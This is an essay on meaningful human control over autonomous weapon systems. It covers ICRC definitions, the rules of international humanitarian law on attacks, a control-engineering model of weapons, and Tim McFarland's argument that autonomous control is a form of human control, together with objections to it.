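# Meaningful human control over autonomous weapon systems

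## Autonomous weapons and the rules that govern attacks

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have used some for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles and shells. Many governments, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and a coalition of campaign groups hold that such weapons must stay under "meaningful human control" (MHC), meaning that people must have enough influence over a weapon's use of force for that force to count as their own. Diplomats have argued about how much influence is enough since 2014, in meetings under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Lawyers, philosophers and engineers have also joined the debate. One school of thought holds that software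 carrying out a task people defined in advance is itself a form of human control.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

Whether a weapon counts as an AWS depends on what it does after activation, whatever its shape or sophistication. The ICRC calls selecting and attacking targets the "critical functions". In its *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), selecting includes searching for, detecting, identifying, tracking and choosing a target, and attacking includes any use of force to neutralise, damage or destroy it. Flying and navigating are not critical functions, so the definition covers land mines but not a drone that steers itself and waits for a pilot's order to fire. An AWS does not need artificial intelligence, and most of those in service in 2019 ran on simple software with fixed rules.

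An autonomous weapon fires when its sensor readings match a target profile, without anyone pointing it at a particular object. The profile is a set of features that the sensors can detect. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) lists heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound and electromagnetic signals among the things the sensors may measure. A profile might combine the radar signature, speed and direction of travel of one type of military vehicle.

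A profile describes a type of object using only features that a sensor can detect, so the user of an AWS does not know which object the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where. An ordinary long-range missile differs because whoever launches it chooses the target, time and place at launch, even if the missile takes a while to arrive. Locking on to a target that someone has already chosen does not make a missile an AWS.

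Some governments have wanted a narrower definition. British military doctrine long reserved the word "autonomous" for a system able to understand higher-level intent. No existing weapon can do this, so under that definition the whole debate is about hypothetical machines. The ICRC instead based its definition on the role of the human. At the expert meeting recorded in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the speakers on the subject agreed that no clear line separates "automated" from "autonomous" weapons. Some participants still objected that the ICRC's definition was too broad for regulation because it includes weapons that states regard as lawful. The ICRC said it was using the definition to identify every relevant weapon, including those that raise no legal problem, so the objection is less serious than it would be if the definition were a list of weapons to ban.

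In September 2026 the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) adopted a working characterisation along the same functional lines. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek press report, describes it as covering one or more weapons that can work together to identify, select and strike a target with force, without human intervention. According to a United Nations speech-recognition transcript that has no official standing, the chair told delegates that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. The chair also said that a system still falls under the characterisation if people set only a category of target beforehand and the system determines which objects within it to strike. The chair distinguished this from a specific group that the people planning the attack have picked out themselves, such as a particular enemy formation.

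A weapon can still be autonomous when people define its class of targets in advance. The definition of an autonomous weapon does not determine whether choosing targets this way keeps the weapon under human control.

Another set of terms classifies weapons by a person's role in the "loop" of sensing, deciding and firing. With a person in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until someone approves that attack. With a person on the loop, the weapon attacks without approval, but someone watches and can stop it. With people out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop an attack after activation. An AWS can have a person on the loop or out of it, but not in it. The ICRC reports that human operators supervise almost all AWS in real time and can intervene. However, a weapon may be described as having a person on the loop even if that person lacks the time, the information or the working link to the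 weapon needed to stop an attack.

### Three cases

Case A is a ship's automatic gun, which navies call a close-in weapon system. A missile heading for a ship leaves too little time for anyone to approve each burst of fire, so the crew switch the gun to automatic mode. Its radar then picks up objects that match the profile of an incoming threat, and the gun fires at them until the crew switch it off.

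A speaker at the ICRC's 2016 meeting described a closely related land-based system, the Counter-Rocket, Artillery and Mortar system, which defends military bases. Its computer receives constant updates on the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and uses them to work out the zones in which it will fire. The rounds self-destruct, so those that miss do less harm on the ground. The commander chooses when to turn the system on, watches it while it runs and can turn it off at any time. For these reasons, the speaker said that the commander keeps the decision to attack, although nobody approves the individual shots. The speaker also said that there had been no reports of harm to civilians in 11 years. Another speaker said that a similar system, Israel's Iron Dome, stopped almost 90% of its targets but had occasionally misidentified friendly aircraft as potential threats.

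Case B is a loitering munition, a cross between a missile and a drone. Someone launches it towards an area, where it circles and attacks anything that fits its target profile. Some existing models search for radars, which they recognise by pre-programmed radio signatures; others could search for a type of vehicle. Israel's Harpy NG can search for radars for up to nine hours. A ship's gun covers the space around the ship against things that fly at it, whereas a loitering munition covers ground that its user may not be able to see, for long enough that what the user knew at launch can go out of date. Both are AWS, and the definition alone gives no reason to worry about one more than the other.

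In Case C, software sifts sensor data and recommends a strike, and a weapon fires only if an officer at a screen approves. This is usually not an AWS, because a person steps in between the selection of the target and the attack. The ICRC leaves such "decision support systems" out of its legal analysis of AWS, and its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI lists them separately. However, if the weapon fires unless the officer objects, the officer is on the loop rather than in it, and the arrangement is an AWS.

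Yet case C raises the same question about control. Suppose the officer has a few seconds for each recommendation and sees only what the software displays. People tend to accept a machine's recommendations without enough independent checking, which psychologists call automation bias, so the officer may do little more than click to approve. The crew in case A approve nothing, but they may well have more control over what their gun hits, because they chose when and where to turn it on and what to use it against. A person's approval of a strike is therefore a poor measure of how much that person controlled it.

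All three arrangements were already common in the last decade. The ICRC's 2019 report cites an admittedly incomplete count by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute of 154 weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting. Of these, 49 met the ICRC's definition of an AWS, and 50 used automatic target recognition to advise a human operator who decided whether to attack. The same report found no AWS in use that attacked people directly without human authorisation. Some countries had armed "sentry" weapons at their borders that picked out human targets, but a person had to authorise the shot.

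Newer reports suggest that this last finding is out of date. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) refers to growing reports that armies already deploy autonomous weapons on the battlefield, and InfoCom mentions reports that Russia and Ukraine are testing fleets of autonomous drones. Such reports are hard to check. As the Turkish outlet Anews noted in November 2026, public information does not always establish how much people were involved in a given attack, and the wreckage of a drone is unlikely to show whether someone approved its final dive.

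### The law of attacks

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, has no general rules written for autonomous weapon systems. Its rules on attacks apply to any weapon, and most of the argument is about four of them.

Distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering are protected. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action, through its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A warship or a military radar contributes by its nature, while a civilian truck that an army has requisitioned to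 carry soldiers to the front contributes by its use, and only while that use lasts.

Case B therefore covers two kinds of target. The legal status of a military radar rarely changes between a munition's launch and its strike, but the status of a truck is less stable. The ICRC points out that a target profile fitted to utility trucks carrying enemy soldiers could just as easily match similarly shaped trucks carrying fleeing civilians. A better sensor would help only up to a point, because the legal difference depends on who is riding in the truck and why.

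Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Harm includes indirect effects that the attacker could reasonably foresee. The attacker makes this judgement beforehand, based on what people could know at the time, and has no common unit for comparing harm with advantage. The judgement can also change within hours, for example if a column of refugees reaches a radar that had no civilians near it earlier in the day.

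Precautions in attack are the steps that attackers must take to spare civilians as far as feasible. Attackers must verify the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce harm to civilians, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out many of these rules, addresses some of the duties expressly to "those who plan or decide upon an attack".

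Article 36 of the same Protocol obliges states to review, when they develop or acquire a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers check, among other things, whether the weapon is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. Stop Killer Robots (2026), the coalition that campaigns for a treaty on AWS, reminded delegates in Geneva in March 2026 that these reviews are already a legal obligation. This is true at least for states that have joined the Protocol. Turkey, which has not joined, stated for the record in September that each state would conduct reviews in accordance with its own obligations, as the United Nations transcript shows.

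None of these duties falls on a machine. The ICRC argues that states and armed groups are abstractions, so the law can only work through human decisions. Those who plan, decide upon or carry out an attack must determine whether it is lawful, and they remain accountable for that judgment. Machines may perform technical tasks in the process. If the gun in case A shoots down an airliner, the legal questions concern the conduct of the crew, the commander and the state that bought it, because the gun itself has broken no law.

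The rules require a judgement about a particular target in particular circumstances, but the user of an AWS makes the last judgement at activation, before there is a particular target to judge. The ICRC concludes that the user must be satisfied in advance that every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. A ship's crew on the open sea can often meet that standard. Someone who sends a munition to look for trucks near a town seems much less able to meet it.

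### Where "meaningful human control" came from

In 2013 a British non-governmental organisation called Article 36, after the provision on legal review, began to circulate papers proposing that international law require meaningful human control over individual attacks. Other campaigners were calling for a pre-emptive ban on AWS, which many governments rejected. The phrase "meaningful human control" got a much better reception, including among those governments.

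Ministers and voters could understand the phrase "meaningful human control" without knowing how a target-recognition algorithm works. It also let diplomats discuss how much control people should have over any weapon without settling what "autonomous" means. Its greatest advantage was its vagueness, which commentators called "constructive ambiguity". A government could endorse human control without giving up any weapons, since it could always say that its own were already under control.

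The ICRC reported in 2016 that government experts broadly agreed that "meaningful", "appropriate" or "effective" human control must remain, but that it was much less clear what type and degree of control this meant. The choice of adjective has since itself been disputed, and the GGE's drafts came to use the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

The agreement leaves open whether human control persists while a weapon carries out a task that people defined earlier. Hardly anyone objects to the ship's gun in Case A, but people can accept it for two different reasons. One is that a sailor is watching with a hand near the switch. The other is that the crew gave the gun a narrow task, in a place and for a period they chose, against objects that are almost certainly missiles. If control requires someone watching, a loitering munition with no radio link is out of human control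 from the moment of launch. But if control depends on the task, the same munition might be under control for its whole flight with nobody watching, provided that people defined its task well enough.

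## The engineering model: a controlled process and its controller

Whether a weapon can stay under human control with nobody watching depends partly on what "control" means, which engineers define fairly exactly. They divide a control system into a controlled process, or plant, which is the thing they want to steer, and a controller, which turns a goal and measurements into commands for the process. With a weapon, the controlled process is the weapon together with its effects on its surroundings, and the controller may be a person, software or both.

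### The parts of a control loop

A heated room with a thermostat has all the parts of the engineering model. Someone sets a goal of 20 degrees. A sensor measures the temperature, and the thermostat compares the reading with the goal. If the room is too cold, the thermostat sends a command that turns the heater on. The room is the controlled process and the thermostat is the controller. Engineers call the heater an actuator, a device through which a controller acts on the process. Tim McFarland, an Australian legal scholar, gives the military example of an electric motor that pivots a gun turret on a signal from the turret's software (*Factors shaping the legal implications of increasingly autonomous military systems*, 2016).

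Now someone opens a window. Engineers call this a disturbance because it changes the process but isn't one of the controller's commands. The sensor keeps sending readings, called feedback, which let the thermostat correct for the cold air even though it has no information about windows.

None of this requires software. James Watt's governor, which dates from about 1788, used metal balls on a spinning frame to hold a steam engine at a steady speed without anyone at the valve. When the engine ran too fast, the balls swung outwards and a linkage partly closed the steam valve. When a heavier load slowed the engine, the balls dropped and the valve opened. In *Autonomy*, the philosopher Michael Wheeler uses the governor to show that governing a machine just means controlling it, so a self-governing machine is one that controls some part of its own activity.

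A controller that receives feedback is closed-loop, and one that receives none is open-loop. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Control Systems* gives an electric toaster as an example of open-loop control. An ordinary toaster heats for a set time, however brown the bread gets. The chapter's example of closed-loop control is a driver, who looks at where the car is on the road and adjusts the wheel.

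Suppose a room loses one degree every ten minutes and a heater on a fixed setting puts one degree back, keeping the temperature at 20. Opening the window increases the loss to two degrees every ten minutes. Under open-loop control, the heater stays on its fixed setting, and the temperature drops by one degree every ten minutes while the window is open. Under feedback control, suppose the controller adds half a degree of heating every ten minutes for each degree the room is below 20. The temperature then falls to 19, 18.5 and 18.25, and eventually settles at 18, so feedback limits the drop but doesn't eliminate it.

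A controller does not need power over everything that affects the process. Wheeler, building on the work of fellow philosopher Daniel Dennett, gives the example of a skilled footballer who cannot control the wind but can allow for it and still score from a free kick. A guided shell that corrects for a crosswind is under control in the same sense. A bus that drives into the shell's path is also a disturbance, but the shell can correct for it only if its sensors detect the bus and its software includes a response.

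### The loop in symbols

Three short equations describe the loop. The first is about the controlled process:

x' = f(x, u, w)

Here x is the state, meaning everything about the process at one moment that affects what happens next. The room's state is its temperature. The state in case B includes the loitering munition's position, speed and fuel, as well as the vehicles and people below. The command is u, the disturbance is w, and x' is the state a moment later. The function f describes how physics, the weapon's mechanics and the behaviour of everyone nearby turn one state into the next.

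y = h(x)

The observation y is what the controller receives, and h describes how the sensors produce it from the state. The observation usually leaves out some information about the state. For example, a thermometer in the hall doesn't measure the temperature in the bedroom.

u = π(y, r)

The goal is r, which engineers call the reference, and π (a label here, not the number) is the rule that turns observations and goals into commands. Most real controllers also use past readings, so y can stand for all observations so far. The rule in an open-loop controller does not use y.

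*Historical introduction*, another textbook chapter, describes engineers as building systems "to accomplish predefined tasks" and lists kinds of uncertainty that limit what control can achieve. These include uncertainty about the initial conditions (the starting value of x), outside disturbances (w) and the rules by which the process changes (the function f). Someone who launches a munition to look for military trucks faces all three. They may not know where the trucks are, whether refugees will turn up on the same road, or how drivers will react when they hear the munition circling overhead.

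A person can act on the loop in three places. They can issue the command u live, by working the heater's switch themselves. They can set the goal r, by turning the dial on the thermostat. Or they can write the rule π beforehand, as the thermostat's designer did. These are often different people, and they know different things when they act. Someone issuing u can respond to what is in front of them. Someone setting r knows the circumstances of the day but not each event to come. The author of π may have worked years earlier and had to guess where the device would end up.

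The author of π is easy to overlook because that person has usually left by the time anything happens. In a chapter of *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (Liivoja and Väljataga, eds., 2021), McFarland discusses a hypothetical cyber weapon whose code describes one type of database. If a system on the network matches the description, the weapon damages it, and otherwise it keeps searching. Whoever wrote the code had already fixed which readings would lead to which command, though an observer might think that the weapon is choosing its targets. McFarland's 2016 article accordingly uses "decide", when it is about a computer, to mean only that the computer starts an action according to its programming instead of on an operator's command.

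The campaigner Peter Asaro drew a similar line in 2019, speaking for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who favour restrictions. He separated "control by use" from "control by design". Control by use is what the operator must do during targeting, which mostly means supplying r and u. Control by design is the job of those who build the weapon and write π. Asaro wanted designers to make weapons that cannot operate without meaningful human control, so on this view good design guarantees the operator a role rather than replacing it.

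### Four weapons

The table applies the model to three familiar weapons and to the ship's automatic gun in case A.

| Weapon | Who sets the goal r | Where the rule π comes from | Who or what issues the command u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle | The soldier, within their orders | The soldier's training and judgement | The soldier, by aiming and pulling the trigger |
| Remotely piloted drone | The pilot and their commanders | The pilot's training and judgement, with autopilot software for routine flying | The pilot, over a radio link, including the command to fire |
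| Homing missile | The person who picks the target and launches the missile | The engineers who wrote the guidance software | The person, for the launch; the guidance computer, for steering |
| Ship's automatic gun (case A) | The crew, who choose when and where to switch the gun on and against what kind of threat | The engineers who wrote the fire-control software | The fire-control computer, for both aiming and firing |

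Even a rifle has an open-loop stage. The soldier gets feedback while aiming but cannot redirect the bullet after firing. Few people see this as a loss of human control, presumably because little can change during the bullet's short flight.

A drone pilot is the clearest case of a person issuing the control signal u in real time, since the pilot steers in response to pictures from the aircraft's camera. McFarland points out that a drone flown this way can stay in the air for a very long time with little autonomy. Long endurance and distance from the operator are therefore poor signs of an autonomous weapon.

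In both the missile and the gun, a computer does the steering or aiming by rules that engineers wrote. But only the gun is an AWS, because its r refers to a description, while the missile's r refers to one object that a person has picked. An engineer could regard this as a small change to r, but it is a large one for a lawyer because the law requires a judgement about the actual target.

### Autonomy as a relation

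McFarland's legal analysis depends on separating the control system from the weapon it controls. This separation lets him treat autonomy as a relationship between the operator and the weapon. Treating the two as one makes an autonomous weapon look as if it has escaped its operator. His chapter adopts a definition from the robotics literature, under which a system is highly autonomous if a person can go a long time without interacting with it. The operator then supplies r instead of u, and much of the work passes to whoever wrote π.

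On this account, autonomy comes in degrees, and the degree can vary within a single weapon. A cyber weapon might search for targets on its own but ask a person before attacking, or it might run unassisted until something unexpected happens and then refer the problem to an operator. Autonomy also does not imply good or bad performance, since handing a task from a person to a computer may improve the result, worsen it, or leave it unchanged.

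McFarland borrows an example from the military lawyer William Boothby, who listed what people do before an autonomous aircraft takes off to look for targets. They decide which area it will search, during what period, and where it may loiter. They fuel it, which limits how long the mission can last. Planners choose the weapons and their fuses. Designers or planners also set how closely an object must match the target profile before the aircraft attacks. Loosening this threshold reduces missed targets but increases wrong hits. None of these choices is a live command to strike a particular object. In the model, the area and period belong to r, the threshold belongs to π, and the fuel limits which states the aircraft can reach.

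This is a good description of how such a weapon works, and someone who wants to ban AWS could accept all of it. McFarland goes further, concluding in a 2018 post on a blog run by the ICRC that autonomous control is itself an exercise of human control. *Operationalising human control*, an article in the military journal Grounded Curiosity, argues instead that human input at earlier stages cannot substitute for control at the time of use. The two sides could fill in the table above identically and still disagree about which of its columns a person has to appear in, which the equations do not settle.

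### What a controller needs

A controller, human or machine, cannot steer a process that its commands do not affect. In control theory, a process is controllable if some series of commands can take it from its present state to any other state the controller might want. A weapon does not need to meet that standard, and the more useful question is whether a command can still stop an attack when someone learns that it should stop. The answer depends on the controller, because a munition without a radio link can be controllable by its own software but not by the person who launched it. For the operator to be able to stop an attack, the weapon needs a working link and something for the command to act on, such as steering fins or a self-destruct charge. The operator also needs to know that the command exists and be allowed to use it.

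A process is observable if the controller can work out its state from the readings it receives over time and the commands it has issued. A failure of observability can be impossible to fix in software. The truck full of soldiers and the similar truck full of fleeing civilians are different states x, but if the sensors produce the same readings y for both, any fixed rule π, however sophisticated, must produce the same command u for both. The designer can add a sensor that distinguishes the trucks. Otherwise the user has to change r, for example by sending the munition only to places where there are no civilian trucks. Armed forces have mostly taken this second course. The ICRC (2026) says that they generally use AWS where civilians are absent or excluded, against targets such as missiles, radars and warships. It also says that these limits on locations and targets have recently been loosening.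 If the sensors have not improved to match, looser limits mean more states that the weapon cannot distinguish.

A human operator needs to know about the weapon as well as the scene. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* puts knowledge of the weapon system first among the bases of control, along with awareness of the situation on the ground and of other objects in the target area. In the model's terms, the operator needs a rough grasp of f and π as well as a good estimate of x. An operator who can see every truck on the road still cannot predict what the munition will hit without knowing what it does when two trucks park side by side.

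Delay is the time between an event and the effect of the controller's response to it. Sensors take time to produce a reading, links take time to carry it, and people take time to think. Correcting hard using old information can be worse than correcting gently, which is one reason engineers who add feedback have to check that the system remains stable. In the room example, with the window shut, a stronger unit that can heat or cool might try to correct the whole error every ten minutes. With fresh readings, it brings the room from 18 degrees back to 20 in one step, but with readings that are ten minutes old, the temperature runs 18, 18, 20, 22, 22, 20 and repeats that cycle indefinitely.

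With weapons, the simpler problem with delay is that the situation changes in the meantime. A truck travelling at 54 kilometres an hour covers 15 metres a second. If a drone pilot's picture is two seconds old, the truck is already 30 metres from where it appears to be, before the pilot has even begun to react. The weapon therefore needs a link fast enough for the situation, and the operator needs enough time left to make a judgement.

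Lawyers have reached similar requirements by a different route. McFarland, in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, a summary of a 2022 article, reasons that people must be able to intervene enough to meet their own duties under IHL. To do so, they need enough information about the attack and enough ability to affect the weapon as circumstances change. These needs are close to observability and controllability. McFarland adds that armed forces have long tolerated gaps in both. Some missiles cannot take new instructions in flight, and land and sea mines may lie unwatched for long periods. This describes practice fairly, but mines are a poor precedent for arguing that such gaps are harmless.

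Most AWS in service use what engineers call supervisory control, in which one control loop surrounds another. In the inner loop, a machine takes readings and issues commands, many times a second if necessary. In the outer loop, a person monitors the machine's performance and changes its goal, switches it to a different rule or turns it off. For the person, the controlled process is the machine plus everything it steers. A passenger-jet pilot who sets a new altitude on the autopilot is exercising supervisory control, and so is the crew in case A.

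The outer loop is there because designers cannot foresee everything. McFarland notes that automated systems tend to fail when they meet problems their developers did not have in mind, and that if no person can step in, the result may be a "runaway failure", in which the weapon keeps making the same mistake. McFarland describes the responsible person's job as managing risk by watching for signs that the weapon is becoming more likely to break the law and acting on them. According to the ICRC's 2019 report, such a supervisor needs awareness of the situation, enough time and a means of intervening. In the same model, these correspond to the outer loop's observability, delay and controllability.

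Because the outer loop is slower than the inner one, supervision protects well against repeated errors but poorly against a single fast one. If the ship's gun opens fire on an airliner, a sailor who notices can stop the next burst but not the rounds already in the air. Whether real supervisors stop even repeated errors is an empirical question.

### Where the model stops

The analyst chooses where to draw the boundary of a control system. If the boundary encloses only a homing missile in flight, the controller is a guidance computer. A wider boundary adds the person who launched the missile to the controller, and a still wider one adds the commanders who ordered the launch and the officials who bought the missile. All of these diagrams are correct. The officer in case C, who approves strikes that software recommends, can also change roles between diagrams. An officer who checks each recommendation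 against other information is part of the controller, while one who approves everything works more like an actuator, passing the software's command to the weapon. An analyst who wants to show that a weapon is under human control can usually find a boundary that puts a human in the controller, which is a reason to ask for the diagram before accepting the claim.

Engineers also use "control" to mean steering a process towards a goal, whatever the goal is and whoever set it. A gun that reliably shoots down airliners because someone entered the wrong profile is well controlled in this sense. If an enemy hijacks a drone's radio link, the enemy controls the drone without any right to, even though its commander still has authority over it. Knowing who has control also doesn't settle who is to blame. McFarland argues in a 2016 article that when software takes over decisions that the law regulates,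 control and responsibility pass from the traditional decision-makers to the people who develop and deploy the system. A diagram can show that control has moved, but the claim that responsibility moves with it needs legal argument.

In *Controlling Humans and Machines* (2016), Bryant Walker Smith traces much of the confusion to the word "control" itself, which can mean to check something or to commandeer it. Smith is a law professor who has written at length about self-driving vehicles, where the same confusion arose earlier. When an automated vehicle is said to be under "control", an engineer might picture a loop with sensors and actuators, a lawyer might think of a person granting authority to an agent, and the public might imagine runaway cars. The law has no single meaning for the word either. The International Court of Justice and the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia disagreed about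 how much control a state must have over another body before that body's acts count as the state's own.

Officials have already had to decide what control means in road law. Two treaties require drivers to be able to control their vehicles at all times, which seemed to be an obstacle to self-driving cars. States amended one of the treaties so that a driver meets the requirement if they can override the automated system or switch it off, even if they never do. The amendment also exempted systems that comply with international vehicle regulations, and these need not allow an override. In the model's terms, the states accepted a well-tested π in place of a person able to issue u. They might not accept the same for weapons, but the amendment shows that governments can write such a rule and still call the result control.

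Smith finds a similar ambiguity in weapons that limit an attack. One could say that Israel's radar-hunting Harpy starts an attack on each radar it finds, or that a person attacked the whole area and the Harpy restricted the attack to radars. Smith thinks the two may be hard to tell apart in practice, and the equations partly support this, because two rules that give the same command for every reading are the same rule. But descriptions like these can lead designers to write different rules for unclear readings. A weapon that attacks everything except what it recognises as civilian will fire at an object it cannot identify, while one that attacks only what it recognises as a radar will not.

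Smith advises describing the control system before using the word. This description covers the system's goals, inputs, processes and outputs, to the extent that a human designer fixes them, and the authority that people or computers have over the rest. Smith also warns that knowing who controls what within a military does not necessarily show whether the military as a whole is under control. In case A, the engineers may have written sound code and the crew may have chosen a sensible time to switch the gun on, while each group assumed that the other had made sure the gun would not fire at airliners.

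## The argument that autonomous control is human control

Tim McFarland's case for treating software as human control rests on the people who write the rule π. He made it in *Autonomous control is human control*, a 2018 post on the ICRC's blog that does not represent the ICRC's own position. The argument has four steps:

1. Software determines how an autonomous weapon behaves, including whether and when it attacks, unless something malfunctions.
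2. People write that software. If the software learns, people write the process by which it learns.
3. A machine does not decide anything in the sense that matters here. It is an object that carries out instructions.
4. So the choice between an AWS and an ordinary weapon is a choice between two kinds of human decision. One is a decision that a person makes live, during the attack. The other is a decision process that people worked out earlier and encoded in software.

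McFarland concludes that autonomous control is an exercise of human control, even if no one can watch the weapon or stop it. On this view, people control a loitering munition through its control system, so the munition does not take over from the person who launched it.

McFarland claims only that people define how the software reaches its results, not that it reaches them as a person would. He also accepts that the operator's decision may change. An operator might still pick every target and leave the machine to carry out the attacks, or might make only a broad, "policy-like" decision to switch the weapon on, knowing that attacks may follow.

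If people already control every AWS through its software, *meaningful* human control must mean something more. McFarland takes it to mean using whatever measures, human or technical, will ensure that an operation follows the commander's intent and meets every legal and ethical constraint. Keeping a person in or on the loop is one such measure, which only some operations will need. A crew could therefore have MHC over the ship's gun in case A without anyone operating or supervising it, if they could show that it would fire only at missiles.

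This account allows armed forces to rely on autonomy only as far as they can show that the weapon will stay within those constraints. They could not show this for a munition that hunts trucks near a town if its sensors cannot tell soldiers' trucks from refugees'. Still, McFarland is optimistic about the law as a whole. The main conclusion of his 2020 book *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Law of Armed Conflict*, according to Westphal's review of the same title, is that IHL presents "no impenetrable barriers" to developing and using such weapons.

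McFarland's first two steps are about where a weapon's behaviour comes from. To conclude from them that people control the weapon, he must also assume that people control a machine whenever they write the rules that determine what it does. He does not defend this assumption, which is more doubtful than the first two steps, and many of the objections are ultimately objections to it.

### Writing a rule and knowing what it will do

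A person can write a rule that completely determines a weapon's behaviour and still not know what the weapon will attack. For example, a weapon might fire whenever more than 6,000 squares are dark in a camera picture made of 100 by 100 squares, each either dark or light. The rule takes one line to write, but the number of possible pictures has more than 3,000 digits. The author could quickly tell whether any given picture would trigger an attack, but could not go through them all to find the ones that show a school bus.

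This matters even when the software works exactly as its author wrote it, as when a truck full of refugees matches a profile meant for army trucks. The author fixed π, but y depended on what was on the road that day.

*What does "Meaningful Human Control" mean*, a short guide on a military ethics website, quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett as holding that A controls B only if A can drive B into whichever of its normal states A wants. A therefore needs both an intention and the ability to carry it out. The guide also draws on Deane Baker's *Should We Ban Killer Robots?* (2022) for the point that a person must know how to exert control to have it. By these standards, whoever wrote the truck profile has only partial control. They can make the munition attack things shaped like army trucks, but they cannot make it attack only the ones carrying soldiers.

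One answer to critics of this argument is that no weapon gives its user complete control. Nathan Wood (2026), of Hamburg University of Technology, defends a newer version of the argument in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*. He gives the example of someone firing a weapon blindly into the air. The shooter does not control where each bullet lands, but Wood thinks the shooter plainly controls the weapon and is using that control negligently and criminally. Wind also moves bullets, but few people would say that a soldier loses control of a rifle on a windy day. Wood argues that people can control the processes they set in motion but never fully control the outcomes.

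Yet Wood also holds that deploying a weapon is not enough for MHC. The user must also be competent, which means knowing the weapon well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do and to narrow the possibilities. It is hard to hold both views. Someone firing blindly into the air cannot foresee where the bullets will land, so either that person lacks MHC or MHC does not require foresight, in which case a commander could have MHC over a weapon without any idea what it would hit. Wood would do better to give up the example of blind firing.

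Software that learns makes it harder for programmers to foresee the results of the rules they write. A reader raised this problem in the discussion under McFarland's post, accepting that programmers have control until the machine learns something, but not seeing how they could anticipate what it might learn. The reply, presumably McFarland's own, was that developers would have to restrict in advance the range of behaviours a weapon could learn and check the learning software, like any other program, to ensure that it caused no undesired behaviour.

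The reply left open whether developers must anticipate every change in the weapon's behaviour or only keep it within acceptable limits. It also left open whether lawyers must review each significant new behaviour or can review the learning process itself. It conceded that the answers could change the debate.

This is a partial concession. In the post, McFarland treats writing a learning process as enough to determine what the weapon does, and therefore to control it. The reply instead attributes much of the control to the limits developers set and the checks they run. If they skipped both, it would be odd to say they controlled what the weapon learned, even though people wrote every line of its code. Wood avoids the problem by excluding weapons that learn in the field from his argument.

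### Whose control it is

The people in McFarland's second step are programmers, but his account of meaningful human control requires the operation to carry out the commander's intent. The commander is usually not one of the programmers.

If an artillery officer fired only at targets that an engineer at an arms company had listed in a sealed envelope five years earlier, a human other than the officer would have chosen the targets. Knowing that the engineer was human would not help a lawyer determine whether the officer had verified the targets.

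McFarland had himself described this transfer of control two years before the post, in *Factors shaping the legal implications of increasingly autonomous military systems*. He added that there may be limits to how well IHL can regulate the changed relationship between soldiers and their weapons.

Such a transfer is compatible with the 2018 argument, because control that passes from the operator to another person is still human control. McFarland writes in 2018 that an AWS does not take control of a weapon from its operators, and he is right that the machine does not end up with the control. But as the earlier claim shows, the operator may still have lost much of it to a programmer.

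Wood deals with this better because he focuses on the person who deploys the weapon. He borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people define the rules a weapon will follow, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. In Wood's view, MHC depends on people being in the policy loop. If a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square and sends a weapon that can do it, each strike on such a vehicle carries out the soldier's wish. Wood calls a weapon used this way "will-extending".

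A commander is in the policy loop to the extent that their choices change what the weapon does. The Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway* requires meaningful control to affect the system's behaviour, and treats responsibility as a separate matter that becomes relevant after an attack has gone wrong. Programmers easily meet this requirement, and so does a commander who picks the area, the hours and the target profile. A commander who accepts the manufacturer's profile and launches where and when headquarters says has much less effect on what the weapon attacks.

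McFarland pays more attention to the operator in his 2022 article. He distinguishes direct control, such as assessing a target, aiming and pulling a trigger, from the much broader measures states take to keep their use of force lawful, including weapon reviews, training, rules of engagement and target vetting. He writes that the legal controversy is mostly about technology that displaces people from direct control. He grants that such technology is unusual among weapon technologies because it is involved in the decisions that lead to violence and removes people from roles the law assumes they will play.

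In 2018 he left open whether a given operation needed anyone in or on the loop. The 2022 article also sets no fixed minimum level of human intervention, but it requires people to be able to meet their own duties under IHL, so the level needed depends on what particular people must do to meet those duties. This implies that a programmer's control cannot replace a commander's where the duty belongs to the commander.

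### Whether anyone decides

Many writers on both sides accept McFarland's third step, that machines do not decide as people do. Wood does not call AI systems "agents", although computer scientists commonly do, and refers to a weapon's "action-outputs" instead of its actions. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen (2024) reaches a similar view from the study of how people work with machines. He argues that systems have only "bounded autonomy", just as people have bounded rationality, the economist Herbert Simon's term for reasoning with limited information and time.

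Others doubt that a weapon of this kind is just a tool. Hughes (2020), in the doctoral thesis *Law, life, death, responsibility, and control*, argues that AWS act as both weapons and fighters because they select and engage targets without human intervention. Hälterlein and Weber, in *"Meaningful Human Control" and Complex Human-Machine Assemblages*, draw on feminist science and technology studies to describe people and machines as an "assemblage" whose parts keep adjusting to each other. They attribute agency to the whole and reject the division between human and machine.

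If Hälterlein and Weber are right, McFarland cannot trace a weapon's behaviour back to an earlier human author, because both the people and the software have changed since. The objection fits case C, where an officer's habits may shift after months of reading the software's recommendations. It is much weaker for a munition with fixed software, which does not adapt to anyone after launch.

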